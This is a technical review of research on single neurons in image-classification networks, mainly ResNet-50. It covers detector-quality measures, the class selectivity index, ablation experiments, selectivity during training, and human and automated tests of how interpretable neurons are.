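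Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that none of the hidden neurons they examined should be called an object detector. Their main evidence comes from AlexNet, with smaller tests on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They did not test ResNet-50.

Researchers recorded the activations of thousands of AlexNet neurons for 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The top images of one late-layer neuron, fc6 number 1199, make it look like a better detector of monarch butterflies than it is. Monarchs appear in 59 of its top 60 images, but those are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the collection. The rest are spread over the neuron's whole range of activations, and 72 of them do not activate it at all.

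A lower threshold finds more butterflies at the cost of more false alarms. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues use a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The butterfly neuron scores 0.82 at its best threshold, but about 99% of the images above that threshold are not monarchs.

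They also measured what share of a class's images activate a neuron more strongly than every image of any other class. The highest share in the network was 8%, for another monarch neuron. A neuron that separated a class perfectly would score 100%, as some neurons do in small recurrent networks trained to remember words.

For VGG-16 and GoogLeNet they examined neurons that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 show buses. These are the neurons they highlight as having the highest IoU for buses in each network:

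| Network | Training set | Neuron | IoU | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Buses in top 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet | Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27 |
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |

All three are more active for buses on average, but none responds reliably to buses alone. Neuron 494 is the biggest problem for Network Dissection, because none of its 100 highest activations comes from a bus.

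These numbers show that the neurons are unreliable detectors, but some of them make the neurons look less selective than they are. Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the AlexNet test images, so a neuron that exceeded its threshold for 90% of monarchs and just 1% of other images would still produce about 1,120 hits and 7,200 false alarms. That means 87% of the images above the threshold would not be monarchs. Similarly, 53 buses in the top 100 is far from perfect but about 180 times what chance would give. ImageNet also assigns only one label to each photograph, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm.

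The best reply to the critique is that a selective neuron can help the layers above it by responding far more to one kind of object than to others, even if it can't reliably identify that object alone. Gale and colleagues accept much of this. They call the choice of threshold for the word "detector" a matter of terminology, and suggest that the butterfly neuron responds to some feature more common in monarchs than in other classes. They also cite evidence that removing the most selective neurons tends to harm performance most on the matching classes.

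The two sides' conclusions differ more than their numbers. In 2020, Bau, Zhu and colleagues presented an aeroplane neuron in VGG-16 as a good detector, with a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of 85.6%. This corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the 0.82 of the butterfly neuron that Gale and colleagues presented as a poor detector. If one photograph in a thousand contained an aeroplane and the aeroplane neuron were equally accurate on photographs with and without them, over 99% of its positive responses would be false positives.

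Bai and colleagues roughly tested how well single layer4 neurons in ResNet-50 detect objects and scenes. They took classes from three other image collections and, for each class, chose the neuron whose description was closest to the class name. They then measured the AUC, the chance that a random image of the class activates the neuron more than a random image of another class. The AUC averaged 0.70 for CIFAR-10, 0.74 for CIFAR-100 and 0.71 for Places365, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so these neurons are informative but not reliable detectors. The test probably underestimates the best neurons, because the researchers chose neurons by description rather than performance, and the network was not trained to recognise most of the classes.

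### Neurons for things that accompany an object

A neuron can also help the network recognise an object without responding to any part of it. If most training photographs of oxen show them pulling carts, the activation of a cart neuron is useful evidence for an ox. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* found several such neurons for the class "ox" in the more extensively trained ResNet-50. The researchers traced the class score backwards through the network to estimate each neuron's contribution, then examined the top images for the neurons that contributed most.

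Some of these neurons respond to horns or short, rough fur, as one would hope. Others respond to carts, palm trees (neuron 1569), watermarks (neuron 800) and Indian people, because the photographs often show farmers ploughing fields. The paper places these neurons in "layer 3", but this must be torchvision's layer4, since layer3 has only 1,024 channels. The paper lists neuron 179 as responding to Indian people but elsewhere describes it as responding to long-furred animals on grass, so the number may be a mistake.

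The palm-tree neuron also matters for the classes "thatch" and "swimming trunks", and the watermark neuron for "Lakeland terrier" and "safe". A palm tree is a plausible clue to a beach, but a watermark has no connection to terriers, so it must be useful only because of where the training photographs happened to come from.

To measure how much these features affect the output, the researchers generated pictures of them without oxen and compared the "ox" scores with those for real ox photographs. With only one feature present, the two sets of scores were easy to tell apart, with an AUC above 0.98. When a picture combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions more than half the time. This effect is substantial but less strange than it seems, because ImageNet has a separate class for ox carts, and a scene likely to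 contain an ox cart may reasonably get a high "ox" score too.

The researchers then checked 26 other classes against lists of features that should matter for each. In every class, some of the important neurons responded to backgrounds or other things that accompany the object, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". For "steel drum", one important neuron responded to people with dark skin, which could lead to unfair errors if the network used skin colour instead of the instrument.

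*LINE* provides further examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It uses neurons from Salient ImageNet, a collection that distinguishes features of an object from features that merely accompany it. Its labels for the accompanying features of "bathing cap" include "head" and "swimsuit". For "seat belt", it labels three neurons "car mirror", while another automatic method, DEXTER, labels them "field", "railway" and "park". Scenery framed by a car window would fit both sets of labels. Other disagreements are harder to explain, such as a "patio" neuron that one method labels "window" and the other "iPod".

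A neuron label that seems out of place does not by itself show that a network relies on a spurious feature. Bai and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-cover classes, and their method labelled 42% of its layer4 neurons "fishing". Setting all of those neurons to zero did not change the accuracy for any class. They are probably inactive on satellite images, in which case the label reflects the ordinary photographs in the probing set. Another 30% of the neurons had labels involving pink or purple, and setting those to zero reduced average accuracy from 95% to 24%. Bai and colleagues call these colours spurious, but colour can be real evidence of land cover, and removing almost a third of a layer might reduce accuracy whatever its neurons respond to.

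## Class-selective neurons and what happens when they are removed

A neuron can respond strongly to a class even if the network could recognise that class without it. For example, several neurons may respond to the orange scales of a goldfish, so removing one might hardly change the goldfish score. To test whether a network depends on a neuron, researchers use ablation: they remove the neuron, usually by setting its whole activation map to zero, and measure the change in accuracy. Much of this work concerns class-selective neurons, which respond far more to one class than to the others.

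### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, based their measure of selectivity on indices from neuroscience. For each image, they average the neuron's activation map, and then they average the results over all the images in each class. The index compares the highest class average, μ_max, with the average over all the other classes, μ_−max:

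SI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. If a neuron's average activation is 3 for goldfish and 1 for the other classes, its index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. An index of 0.7 means that the class that activates the neuron most does so about 5.7 times as strongly as the other classes do on average.

A neuron can have a high index and still respond to many classes. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 1 for each of 100 dog breeds and 0 for the other 900 classes. Then μ_max is 1, μ_−max is 99/999 (about 0.1), and the index is 0.82. Gale and colleagues found an index above 0.9 for 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they examined in AlexNet's last hidden layer. The butterfly neuron that they judged a poor detector had an index of 0.92.

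The index can also be too low for a neuron that carries a little information about every class, as Morcos and colleagues point out. Chance inflates scores, because μ_max is the largest of 1,000 averages. With 50 images per class, a neuron with no preference would score about 0.19 if the standard deviation of its activations equalled their mean.

### How selectivity changes during training

Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random starts, each for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. At every epoch, they used the 50,000 validation images to calculate the index for every channel at the end of every block.

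Average selectivity rose sharply in all four stages during the first epoch. In layer1 to layer3 it fell over the next few epochs and then levelled off, while in layer4 it stayed high. It settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 in layer1 and layer2, 0.4 in layer3 and 0.7 in layer4. Since layer1 neurons respond to small patches, their preference for a class presumably reflects a colour or texture that is common in pictures of that class.

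The rise in selectivity was already visible after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the first epoch, in a network saved ten times per epoch. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 ended up with similar levels of selectivity in each stage, but the early rise appeared only in their layer3 and layer4.

### Removing selective neurons from ResNet-50

Ranadive and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of neurons from one stage at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the trained networks, removing the most selective neurons from layer1, layer2 or layer3 harmed accuracy less than removing random ones, but in layer4 it did more harm. The layer4 result is easier to understand, because fc computes the class scores directly from the averages of the final layer4 maps.

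One possible reason for the result in the earlier stages is that selective neurons are nearly inactive for most images. Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 3 for goldfish and 0.1 for every other class, while another averages 1 for every class. Setting the first to zero barely changes the next layer's input for 999 of the 1,000 classes, but setting the second to zero changes it for all of them. This can't be the whole explanation, since it should apply to layer4 as well.

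Morcos and colleagues had already removed single neurons from a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and found that the selective ones mattered no more than the others, even in later layers. This seems to conflict with Ranadive and colleagues' layer4 result, although they describe the two as consistent.

The difference may come from removing one neuron at a time rather than many. If three neurons carry the same information about goldfish, removing one does little harm, but removing all three may do a lot. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 study by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity similarly appeared useful when neurons were removed cumulatively, but not when they were removed singly.

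Ranadive and colleagues repeated their removals on networks saved at different points in training. To compare epochs, they rescaled each network's accuracy to run from 0 to 100 and summed it as they removed more neurons, so a lower total meant more damage. In layer1 and layer3, removing selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later. The trend was less clear in layer2. Random removal did about the same damage throughout training.

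They conclude that selective neurons are important early in training. Removing these neurons did more damage early in training than later, but at every epoch, removing random neurons from these three stages did even more damage.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows how a trained network copes with losing a neuron that was present throughout its training. It can't show whether the network could have learned to manage without selective neurons. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos changed the quantity that training minimises:

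loss = classification loss − α · (average SI)

They average the index within each layer first and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it.

Reducing selectivity in this way improved the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by over 2%. In ResNet-20, a small network for the CIFAR-10 dataset, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 caused no loss of accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 caused a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

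The penalty also seemed to reduce selectivity in mixtures of neurons, so the networks had probably not just moved it there from single neurons. These results are good evidence that small networks can classify images well with neurons that are much less selective than the ones they normally learn.

Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty to ResNet-50 to test whether the early rise in selectivity is useful. They penalised only layer1 to layer3, with α = −20, and trained five networks in each condition. Penalising selectivity from epoch 0 prevented the early rise and clearly lowered both training and validation accuracy. Penalising it from epoch 5, after the rise, had almost no effect on accuracy. Starting at any epoch from 1 to 5 gave similar results, so the first epoch, epoch 0, seems to be the one that matters.

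With a penalty strength of α = −1, starting at epoch 0 made little difference, but at −5 it made the networks worse. Leavitt and Morcos had found that penalties stronger than about −1 to −5, depending on the network, did serious harm when applied throughout training. ResNet-50 could tolerate −20 if the penalty started late.

The penalty may harm early training for reasons other than the loss of selectivity. With α = −20, an average index of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or 6.9, so at the start the penalty is nearly as large as the classification loss. *Rewarding* selectivity early in training also lowered accuracy, even with α = 1 and only during one epoch. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but the drop could also mean that the first epoch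 is easy to disrupt.

Networks can recover from the disruption if the penalty stops early. When Ranadive and colleagues switched it off after the first four epochs, the network matched the normal one's accuracy by about epoch 20. When they left it on, the network had still not caught up after 60 epochs. They call early selectivity "critical to the successful training of the network", which seems too strong, because a network can miss the early rise in selectivity and still reach normal accuracy.

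### Selective neurons as early shortcuts

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons begin as shortcuts. They argue that early in training the network behaves almost like a linear function, so its later layers mostly pass on what the earlier ones compute. A layer1 neuron that responds to orange could then raise the goldfish score almost directly, helped by the skip connections. Once the later layers learn better features, the network no longer needs this crude signal, and the selectivity that remains in the early layers is left over from early training.

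Their evidence comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers represent the same images as similar to one another. CKA between layer1 and the last parts of the network was high in the first few epochs and then dropped. This fits the shortcut account but doesn't test it directly, because two layers can be similar without the later one relying on selective neurons in the earlier one. A more direct test would be to remove the selective neurons' contribution to the skip connections during the first epoch.

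The smaller ResNets complicate the account because a penalty from epoch 0 harmed ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 too, although their selectivity doesn't rise early in layer1 or layer2. The rise in layer3 might be enough to explain the harm, or the penalty might do damage in some other way. Ranadive and colleagues leave the mechanism an open question.

### Damage to particular classes

The studies by Morcos, Leavitt, Ranadive and their colleagues mostly measure average performance over all classes, which can hide severe damage to a few. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured accuracy for each class separately, using AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet or Places.

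In the AlexNet trained on Places, one neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the neurons in that layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

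Zhou and colleagues agree with Morcos and colleagues that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much its removal affects *overall* accuracy. If anything, removing the more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less. But the more selective a neuron was, the more its removal tended to reduce accuracy on the class it affected most. Leavitt and Morcos note that this class isn't always the one the neuron prefers.

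Removing single neurons probably has weaker effects in ResNet-50, for two reasons. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation throughout, and when Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, removing single neurons caused smaller drops in accuracy on individual classes. ResNet-50 also has 2,048 neurons at the end of layer4, compared with 256 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so each one may matter less.

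Bau and colleagues (2020) give the clearest example of a few neurons supporting a class. In a VGG-16 trained on Places365, they removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, one at a time, and measured how well the network could still distinguish each scene class from the others. The four neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

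| Neurons removed | Ski resort against other scenes (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 neurons are necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts in this network. The pattern held for other classes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy for that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues chose the neurons using training images and tested their removal on validation images, so the effect isn't just a result of fitting the choice of neurons to the images used for testing.

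Classes share these neurons. With 20 neurons listed for each of 365 classes, each of the 512 neurons appears on about 14 lists on average. Bau and colleagues also found that neurons important to many classes matched a labelled concept best. A snow neuron can help the network recognise ski resorts, glaciers and other snowy scenes, so it may be important even if its class selectivity is modest.

The closest test on ResNet-50 itself is in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, which groups channels that tend to contribute to the output together and finds the groups most associated with each class. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most associated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This suggests that small sets of neurons can be important to a class in ResNet-50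 too.

The study also found that destroying recognition of a class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by their contribution to the output than when they were chosen by their activations. How strongly a neuron responds to a class is therefore an imperfect guide to how important it is for recognizing that class. *NeurFlow* (2025) found a similar contrast in GoogLeNet, where removing a selected group of neurons from one late layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing random neurons had little effect.

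*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. A channel in ResNet-50 depends on dozens to thousands of weights, so the paper's results from removing single weights don't show what happens when a whole channel is removed.

### What removing a neuron can and cannot show

If removing a neuron makes the network worse at recognizing a class, the network was using that neuron, or at least was disrupted by the value that replaced it. A neuron may also have been in use even if removing it does no harm, because others can carry the same information. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) tested this by removing 2,720 channels, one at a time, from networks that classify CIFAR-100 images. Removal tended to do less damage when a small group of other channels in the same layer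 could reproduce the missing channel's activations. The effect was modest, so this kind of redundancy explains only part of why removing some neurons does more damage than removing others.

Later layers can also compensate for removed neurons. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found similar compensation after removing whole blocks from another kind of vision model. The compensation depended on what the missing block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

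Because ResNet-50's skip connections let successive blocks add to the same channel, a channel set to zero after one block can become active again after the next. Removing a neuron at one block's output therefore doesn't remove the channel from the whole stage.

The effect of removing a neuron also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Zero is normal for a neuron that is usually inactive, but it may be very unusual for one that responds to almost every image. The later layers then receive a combination of activations that did not occur in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a neuron's value deletes the information it carried and can also insert misleading information. To reduce the second kind of harm, they search for the constant value that does the least damage.

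The test used GPT-2-small, a language model, on a task that involves completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average value. Most of these components' apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero. That share could be quite different in ResNet-50, where a ReLU makes zero a common value.

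Setting neurons to their average activation can do more damage than setting them to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in networks trained on CIFAR-10. A neuron that is usually off but strongly active for a few images has an average above zero, so setting it to that average makes it slightly active for every image.

Some recent experiments on ResNet-50, like the object removals in *LINE*, change the image instead of the neuron. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) replaces the image patch that most activates a neuron in layer3 or layer4 and measures the change in activation. These experiments can show what causes a neuron to respond, but not whether the network's performance depends on that response.

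*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) shows that a neuron's selectivity does not always predict its effect on performance. In a network that reconstructs images with missing patches, some neurons respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise, but restoring those neurons' activations did not improve the reconstructions.

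## How well people can predict a neuron, and neurons with several meanings

Someone who understands what a neuron responds to should be able to predict its response to a new image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this idea to test how well people understand single neurons in nine image classifiers. Three of the nine were versions of ResNet-50: one with standard training on ImageNet, one trained adversarially, and one trained like CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

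### The two-choice test

In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, the queries, one from each end of the neuron's range. The participant picked the query that fitted the strongly activating set better. A neuron's interpretability score is the percentage of answers that participants got right, and guessing gives 50%. Participants didn't have to describe what the neuron responds to or know that the images were related to a neural network.

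The researchers tested 84 neurons per model, and 30 people judged each neuron. They split the resulting 2,520 trials among 63 participants, who did 40 each. They recruited people online, gave them practice trials, and included five obvious questions to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. Of more than 130,000 answers, 76,000 passed the quality checks.

The researchers picked a layer at random and then a neuron within it, so a narrow early layer counted as much as a wide late one. They left out the first convolution but included the outputs of other convolutions and of batch normalisation, where values can be negative. For a neuron with negative values, the "weak" images are the ones that produce the most negative values. A participant can therefore answer correctly by recognising what the weak images have in common. A high score shows that people can tell the two ends of a neuron's range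 apart, but not necessarily that they know what activates it.

Scores for single neurons are also noisy. With 30 answers, a neuron whose true score is 80% typically scores about 7 points above or below that. A neuron that nobody understands has about a 2% chance of scoring 70% or more.

### Photographs, synthesised images and layers

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for each of the nine models, including the three ResNet-50s. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of neurons to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed smaller ones. But they found no sign that bigger models or training sets make neurons easier to understand. People did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

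The researchers also ran the test with feature visualisations as references. In principle, these should be clearer than photographs. Photographs that activate a feather neuron mostly show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the neuron responds to feathers, beaks or the greenery behind them. A feature visualisation is synthesised, so it should contain only what activates the neuron. For each neuron, the researchers searched for the most varied set of visualisations that activated it at least as strongly as any photograph did.

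Photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses more than synthesised images did in all seven models tested with both. The researchers did not test synthesised images on the two vision transformers, because there is no accepted way to make them for those models. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher with synthesised images than the standard one did, and higher than every other model except GoogLeNet, but photographs were still much more useful. People also seemed worse at judging their own accuracy with synthesised images. Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones in almost every model when people saw photographs, but in two models at most when they saw synthesised images.

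Photographs have an advantage in this test because the queries are photographs too. A participant can match a bird in a query to a bird in the references without working out which part of the bird the neuron responds to. The result therefore shows that photographs are better for predicting responses to other photographs, but they may still be worse at isolating the cause of a response.

Depth made little difference in the standard ResNet-50. The rank correlation between a layer's position and its average score was 0.16, and in the adversarially trained copy it was 0.09. Neither was significant. In the CLIP-trained copy the correlation was 0.39 and significant, so later layers tended to be easier to understand. The researchers suggest that training on a very large collection may make later layers easier to understand and early layers harder. They found no clear relationship between how easy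 a neuron is to understand and either how concentrated its activation is in one spot or how rarely it is active.

### Less extreme images

The queries in the basic test were images that activated the neuron unusually strongly. To allow for 20 trials per neuron, the researchers took the 180 training images with the highest activations as references and the next 20 as queries. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so all 200 come from the top 0.016%.

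For the standard and CLIP-trained ResNet-50s, they repeated the test with queries from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, keeping the same references. Scores dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. With synthesised references, scores fell almost to chance. Nearly every neuron became harder to predict, and the easiest neurons in the basic test didn't reliably stay the easiest.

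The move to the 99th percentile, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe as a small change, is large in terms of rank, from around the 190th image to around the 12,800th. But an image at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than 99% of images do, and a useful description of the neuron should cover it.

The harder test might be unfair if a neuron responds to one thing at its highest activations and another just below them, because the references would then contain no information about the queries. The researchers looked at the activations of 15 GoogLeNet neurons and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate bump at the top. They infer that the queries and references show the same kind of behaviour. This is weak evidence, since responses to two different things can easily blend into one smooth distribution. At least one ResNet-50 neuron, number 136 in layer4, responds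 to dogs at lower activations and snow at its highest. People fail the test on a neuron like this because the references are incomplete.

### Replacing people with a similarity measure

The human study cost about $12,000 and covered 767 neurons. Testing every neuron in GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participant with LPIPS, a measure that compares two images by the activations they produce in an older classifier such as AlexNet. For each query, their program finds the closest match among the nine strongly activating references, then picks the query with the better match. On ResNet-50, its choices agreed fairly well with human answers in layer1 and layer2, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but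 not in later layers. This makes sense if LPIPS mainly detects similar colours and patterns, since a person can immediately see that two photographs of dogs belong together even when they share few of either.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity measure, DreamSim, which combines several modern vision models and is tuned to human judgements of similarity. Their machine interpretability score starts from the average similarity s(q, E) between a query q and a set of references E. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

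p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } )

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating queries, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the matching sets of references. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant chosen to give the scores the same range as human scores. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong set and 0.30 to the weak set, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The brackets are then 0.30 and −0.10, and the first minus the second is 0.40, which favours the correct answer. If the two reference sets look alike, both brackets are close to zero and p is close to 0.5. The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

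For single neurons, the correlation with human scores was 0.80. Noise in the human scores would limit even an ideal measure to about 0.82, so there is little room for improvement on these data. The same calculation with LPIPS gave a correlation of about 0.5.

Zimmermann and colleagues then tested whether the score could predict human results. They chose the 42 ResNet-50 neurons with the highest machine scores (0.99 on average) and the 42 with the lowest (0.59) from those not yet tested on people, and did the same for GoogLeNet. New participants scored close to these predictions. The 80% average for ResNet-50 therefore covers a wide range, from neurons that people predict almost perfectly to neurons for which they do little better than guessing.

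### What the machine score shows about layers and training

Because the score needs no participants, the researchers could calculate it for more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. The average score across these models starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily through the middle and drops again in the last tenth. A correlation with depth would partly miss a pattern that falls, rises and falls again, which may be one reason the human study found so little effect of layer in ResNet-50. The first fifth of ResNet-50 ends at about the boundary between layer1 and layer2, and layer2 is also where human raters rated CLIP-Dissect's labels lowest. But the curve is an average over many designs, so ResNet-50's own curve may look different.

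Neurons in wider layers also tended to score higher. This would fit the idea that neurons in narrow layers have to represent several features each, although wider layers are often deeper in the network too. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5), but the differences are modest, with model averages ranging from 0.80 to 0.91.

The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and calculated the score after each one. The score was already above 0.5 before training, because even random filters respond to colour, and people can see when two images have similar colours. It jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch and then declined as accuracy improved. Most of the jump came from later layers, while early layers barely changed.

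They propose that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, a colour that makes a picture slightly more likely to show a fish, and later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder for people to recognise. Ranadive and colleagues found that class selectivity in ResNet-50 also rises sharply in the first epoch, but in all four stages. The two measures may reflect related changes, but they can't be measuring the same thing.

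### What happens below the top images

The basic two-choice test, like most neuron descriptions, covers only the images that activate a neuron most. The CLIP-Dissect examples showed that a label can fit these images but not those that activate the neuron less, especially if the label names something more complex than a colour.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from its top images. They set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn and recorded how the accuracy and the loss changed for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activate the neuron most:

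| Images with the highest activations | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% |

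In layer4, a neuron's effect on each of its top 100 images is about ten times its effect on an average image, but these images are so few that they account for only 2% of its total effect. In conv1, a neuron's effect is spread almost evenly over all images. MILAN generates its descriptions from the top 15 images, which account for about 0.25% of the effect of an average ResNet-50 neuron.

These percentages probably understate the importance of the top images. The method counts every change, helpful or harmful, so thousands of tiny changes on ordinary images can together outweigh a few large ones. Setting a neuron to zero can also disrupt the network in ways mostly unrelated to the information the neuron carried. But even the top 10% of images account for less than half of the effect in every layer, so a description that fits only the top 0.1% leaves out most of what the neuron does.

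### Describing a neuron as a weighted sum

A single label can't say that a neuron responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron with a sum:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + … + constant

P is the probability that a concept is present in the image. It comes either from ImageNet's labels, extended with broader categories such as "mammal", or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that estimates the probability of each concept separately. This matters because one photograph can show several concepts.

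The method first fits weights for all the concepts at once to the neuron's activations on a large set of images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then rebuilds the explanation one concept at a time, choosing from the most promising candidates. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if no addition raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02. The fit uses the neuron's whole range of activations, unlike a description based on top images. Explanations for layer4 neurons have between four and five concepts on average.

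Layer4 neurons 1439 and 62 are two of the randomly selected examples, shown here with each concept's weight after its name:

| Neuron | Using ImageNet labels | Using SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1439 | birdhouse 2.26, slot machine 1.17, wind instrument 1.12, rodent 0.90; constant 0.55 | ocarina 5.03, birdhouse 2.77, rodent 2.28, harmonica 1.98; constant 0.52 |
| 62 | lemur 2.12, beverage 1.19, mammal 0.36; constant 0.44 | cup 3.52, lemur 3.20, Newfoundland dog 2.89, spitz 2.55, angora 1.97, mammal 1.32; constant 0.41 |

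According to the label version, neuron 62 should have an activation of 2.12 + 0.36 + 0.44 = 2.92 for a lemur, which is also a mammal. It should have 1.63 for a drink and 0.44 for an unrelated picture. CLIP-Dissect's label for this neuron is "madagascar", which covers the lemurs but not the cups.

The sum still predicts activations only roughly. Both neurons exceed 5 for their top few images, well above the 2.92 that the label version predicts for any lemur. The predictions correlate only moderately with real activations, though better than single labels do. A sum also can't express a condition, such as a response to dogs only when there is snow, whereas a logical formula with AND could. Because the concepts apply to whole images, the method can't show where in an image a neuron is active, which matters most in early layers.

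### Several meanings, or one pattern without a name

A plot of neuron 136's activations shows that it responds to two distinct kinds of image. Most of the images that activate it strongly show snowmobiles, skis and sleds, while dogs and similar animals are common at lower activations. Methods that use only the top-activating images miss the dogs. The images that activate neuron 140 also change with activation level, but only from one kind of bird to another, so "bird" is a reasonable label throughout.

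Neuron 1439 is harder to judge. It may respond to small dark circles, which would explain most of the objects that make it seem polysemantic: birdhouses, ocarinas, harmonicas and rodents. A birdhouse has a round entrance, an ocarina has finger holes, and a rodent has small dark eyes. MILAN's description of the neuron also mentions "black dots". Another layer4 neuron combines coral reefs and aquarium fish with digital clocks. It may respond to bright colours against a dark background, since its SigLIP explanation also includes "fluorescent" and "darkness". A list of unrelated objects isn't enough to show that a neuron has several meanings, because the list contains only things that have names and can miss a visual feature they share.

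*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* proposes automatic measures for this. The method takes the images that most activate a neuron, about 30 for ImageNet networks, and crops each to the part that contributes to the activation. CLIP then turns each crop into a list of numbers, with similar lists for crops that have similar meanings. Clarity measures how coherent the crops are, and polysemanticity measures whether they represent several concepts. Redundancy measures whether different neurons represent the same concept.

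Clarity and polysemanticity are related but distinct. A neuron with thirty crops of dog ears would be clear. One with fifteen crops of horses and fifteen of keyboards would be less clear, and also polysemantic, because each half makes sense by itself. One whose thirty crops share no visible theme would be unclear, but with no identifiable meanings to separate.

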